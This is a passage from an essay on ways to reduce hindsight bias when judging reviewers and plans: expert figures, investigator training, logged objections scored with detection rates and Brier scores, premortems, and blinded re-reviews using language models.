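Showing people both possible endings worked better. In a direct test, Kneer and Skoczen found that it reduced the effect on negligence judgments (*p* = .031). This remedy requires less effort from people than the one Arkes and colleagues used, because the researchers supplied the alternative ending.

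When people saw the two farmers side by side, with only luck separating the cases, about four in five rated them equally negligent. The difference in ratings when people see only one case therefore looks like a mistake by their own standards, although some may have realised what the researchers were testing and tried to be consistent. But only about half thought both farmers deserved the same punishment.

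Kneer and Skoczen's conclusion that the expert's figure worked best and cancelled out the hindsight bias is too strong for negligence. The remaining effect of 0.28 comes from 169 people, so a rough 95% interval runs from just below zero to almost 0.6. The expert's figure may have removed the effect or hardly changed it. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection while testing a repaired car, the ending also had no clear effect on judgments of negligence once an expert had given the odds, which makes the result more believable.

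In a real case, the expert usually knows the outcome too. The 5% in the story is accurate because the researchers set it, but an expert who examines a flooded farm could estimate 30% because of his own hindsight bias, and the court would then adopt his error. Kneer and Skoczen warn that courts should choose such experts with great care.

Another problem is that an expert on floods estimates how likely a flood was, while judging a missed flaw requires knowing what share of competent reviewers would have named it. The 02:30 copy was almost certain to fail, and hearing this would only make the reviewer look worse. A blinded re-review can estimate that share. Before deciding whether the reviewer was careless, a manager could read that 15 of 100 engineers had noticed the clock change.

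Even a correct figure may not change what the manager does next. In the main story, about two-thirds of the ending's effect on punishment did not depend on how likely people thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought the farmer was.

### Teaching investigators about tunnel vision

MacLean's 2010 University of Victoria dissertation, *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, tested a training remedy on people who investigate workplace accidents. In a survey for the dissertation, investigators reported that they typically know the workers and equipment involved, and most saw this knowledge as an advantage. They also collect the evidence and decide the cause themselves, so an early suspicion can affect both.

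MacLean then ran a mock investigation, first with undergraduates and later with professional investigators. Participants first learned that either a worker or a piece of equipment had a history of being unsafe. They then read a summary of the accident, judged how far each factor had caused it, asked for more information, and judged the cause again after seeing additional evidence. The safety history biased the responses of both students and professionals. "Tunnel vision education", which taught some participants beforehand about the tendency to look for evidence that supports their existing beliefs, reduced the bias in both groups.

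These experiments don't show that training reduces hindsight bias, because all the participants knew that an accident had happened, and MacLean varied only what they knew about the worker or the machine. The bias in these experiments is more like that of a critic who hears that the November reviewer "has always been sloppy" and then finds sloppiness in every comment he wrote. An organisation could avoid that problem by removing the reviewer's name from the file.

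Still, teaching worked here when Fischhoff's warning failed. Perhaps a lesson does more than a paragraph of instructions. Investigators who suspect a worker can also act on the lesson by checking the machine, whereas a critic who knows about the clock change has no similar way to set that knowledge aside.

### Objections written down in advance

If people can't reconstruct what they would have thought, an organisation can record what they think at the time, because memory is unreliable. In a second experiment, Fischhoff had people answer questions, showed them the correct answers about an hour later, and asked them to recall their original probabilities. In 72% of the cases where they misremembered, they recalled giving the correct answer a higher probability than they had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence notes that 84% of participants showed the bias when recalling their predictions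 about President Nixon's trips in 1972. The bias was stronger after three to six months than after two weeks, and a plan can easily take that long to fail.

For an advance record, reviewers log each specific objection before anyone carries out the plan, with a probability and a test that will settle whether they were right. If the November reviewer had thought of the clock change, his entry might have looked like this:

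| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan and date | Nightly database backup, corrected version, 14 November |
| Objection | The 02:30 job will not run on the night the clocks go forward |
| Probability | 60% (I don't know which scheduler we use or its time zone) |
| Counts as correct if | The log shows no completed copy for the last Sunday in March |
| Possible harm | Loss of up to a day of orders if the main disk also fails |
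| Date for scoring | 1 April |
| Result | *Left blank until then* |

On 1 April, someone opens the log and fills in the last line. The entry is correct if the copy is missing, even if the disk survived and nobody lost an order.

Suppose reviewers at the company log their objections to 60 plans over a year. By the end, 12 plans have turned out to contain a serious flaw, and 48 look sound. The company decided at the start to count an objection as strong if the reviewer gave it a probability of at least 30%. Reviewers made a strong objection that named the actual flaw in 5 of the 12 flawed plans, and they made strong objections to 12 of the 48 that look sound.

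detection rate = 5 ÷ 12 = 42%

false-alarm rate = 12 ÷ 48 = 25%

The probabilities also allow the company to check how well each reviewer judges risk. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared differences between the stated probability and the result:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability in the entry, and *o* is 1 if the objection proved correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A reviewer with two correct objections out of ten scores 0.65 if he gave them all a probability of 90%, but only 0.16 if he gave them all 20%. A reviewer who always predicts disaster therefore scores badly. The Brier score covers only the objections reviewers wrote down, so the company still needs the detection rate to account for the flaws nobody mentioned.

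Writing the entry probably won't protect the reviewer from hindsight bias. The people who estimated the farmer's flood risk in advance did much the same thing, and it hardly reduced their bias. A record helps only if someone looks it up and uses its figures instead of their own impression.

When scoring objections, the company has to count those that led to a repair separately, or test the original version of the plan, as with warning memos. Flaws that surface after the scoring date make the detection rate look too high. A reviewer could also log 200 objections, each with a probability of 1%, so that he can claim to have foreseen whatever goes wrong. These would hardly hurt his Brier score, which is one reason to set the threshold for a strong objection before the year begins.

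Unlike a blinded re-review, an advance record doesn't require hiding the outcome, because reviewers write it before the outcome occurs. They are also doing their normal work on real plans. But each plan usually has only one or two reviewers, so the record is better for estimating how often reviewers catch flaws in general than for judging how foreseeable a particular flaw was.

### The premortem

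A premortem is meant to help reviewers find more flaws in a plan before it goes ahead. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader tells a team that already knows the plan to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down causes, and then they take turns reading them out. The team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

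Klein supported the method with research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he said showed that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Their 1989 paper, *Back to the Future*, doesn't show that. It found that people gave more reasons for an event when they regarded it as certain, and that whether the event was in the past or the future mattered little. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but didn't check them against what later happened to real plans, so the extra reasons could all have been wrong.

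In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using a premortem or another method such as listing pros and cons. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. This is an improvement if people were overconfident, but it could also make them doubt a sound plan. Lower confidence also doesn't show that anyone found a real flaw.

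The method could plausibly work because it leads a reviewer to ask questions that an ordinary reading of the plan gives him no particular reason to ask. A reviewer of the backup plan who imagines that the company has lost a day of orders will ask why there was no recent copy. The disk might have been full, or the job might not have run. If he then asks why a job that had worked for months would not run one night, he might think of the clocks. But he has to work this out himself, whereas the critic in April already knows that the job was skipped.

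The same mechanism could raise false alarms. Students in Fischhoff's study thought a Gurkha victory more likely after being told, falsely, that it had happened. A team that imagines the failure of a sound plan may similarly persuade itself that the plan is dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving old plans, some flawed and some sound, to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. Half the reviewers would use a premortem and half would spend the same time on an ordinary critique. If the premortem raised the detection rate from, say, 30% to 45% and left the false-alarm rate unchanged, that would be evidence that it helps reviewers tell flawed plans from sound ones.

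### Remedies for language models

Some of these remedies are easy to try on language models because they only require a different prompt. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether a model gives better answers when it has to produce five estimates instead of one. The idea comes from studies showing that averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy.

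The model gives each of its five estimates a weight, and a program calculates the weighted average. When asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that a keen birdwatcher also drove lorries for a living at 2%. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.925%. The five estimates come from a single response, so they aren't independent.

Jhang's hindsight test, part of a study published in November 2026, used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models estimated the probability of each consequence without knowing what had happened. In separate sessions, they were told that one had occurred but asked to predict from the situation alone.

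When told to set the outcome aside and give a single number, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) on average gave a consequence a slightly lower probability after learning that it had occurred, the opposite of hindsight bias. They may have overcorrected, though Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside, so such an instruction can change a model's answers, though not necessarily for the better.

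Asking for five estimates instead of one had no consistent benefit. It raised the hindsight estimates of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting by 4.5 points, but part of this rise could be a correction because the model's single estimates had been too low. In another condition, the models learned that a consequence had occurred and had to say how likely it was to be true, so the right answer was 100%. In that condition, asking for five estimates increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet's by 4.2.

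In a later experiment on probability problems with known answers, Jhang found that merely asking for weights increased errors by about two to four points. Using the weights to calculate the average made almost no difference. An organisation that adds such a step to its prompts could make the answers worse while making them look more careful.

None of these questions involved a plan or a reviewer who had missed something. The situations were also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons from bad luck is closer to plan review. In that experiment, instructing models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand helped some a great deal and others hardly at all.

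A person who has heard about the skipped backup can't forget it, but an organisation that uses a model as a reviewer can open a new session with the same model and leave out the incident report. If the model can't learn the outcome some other way, such as from its training data, the organisation can run a blinded re-review in fifty such sessions and count how many name the clock change. The count shows what this model would have caught, which may differ a good deal from what a human reviewer would have caught.
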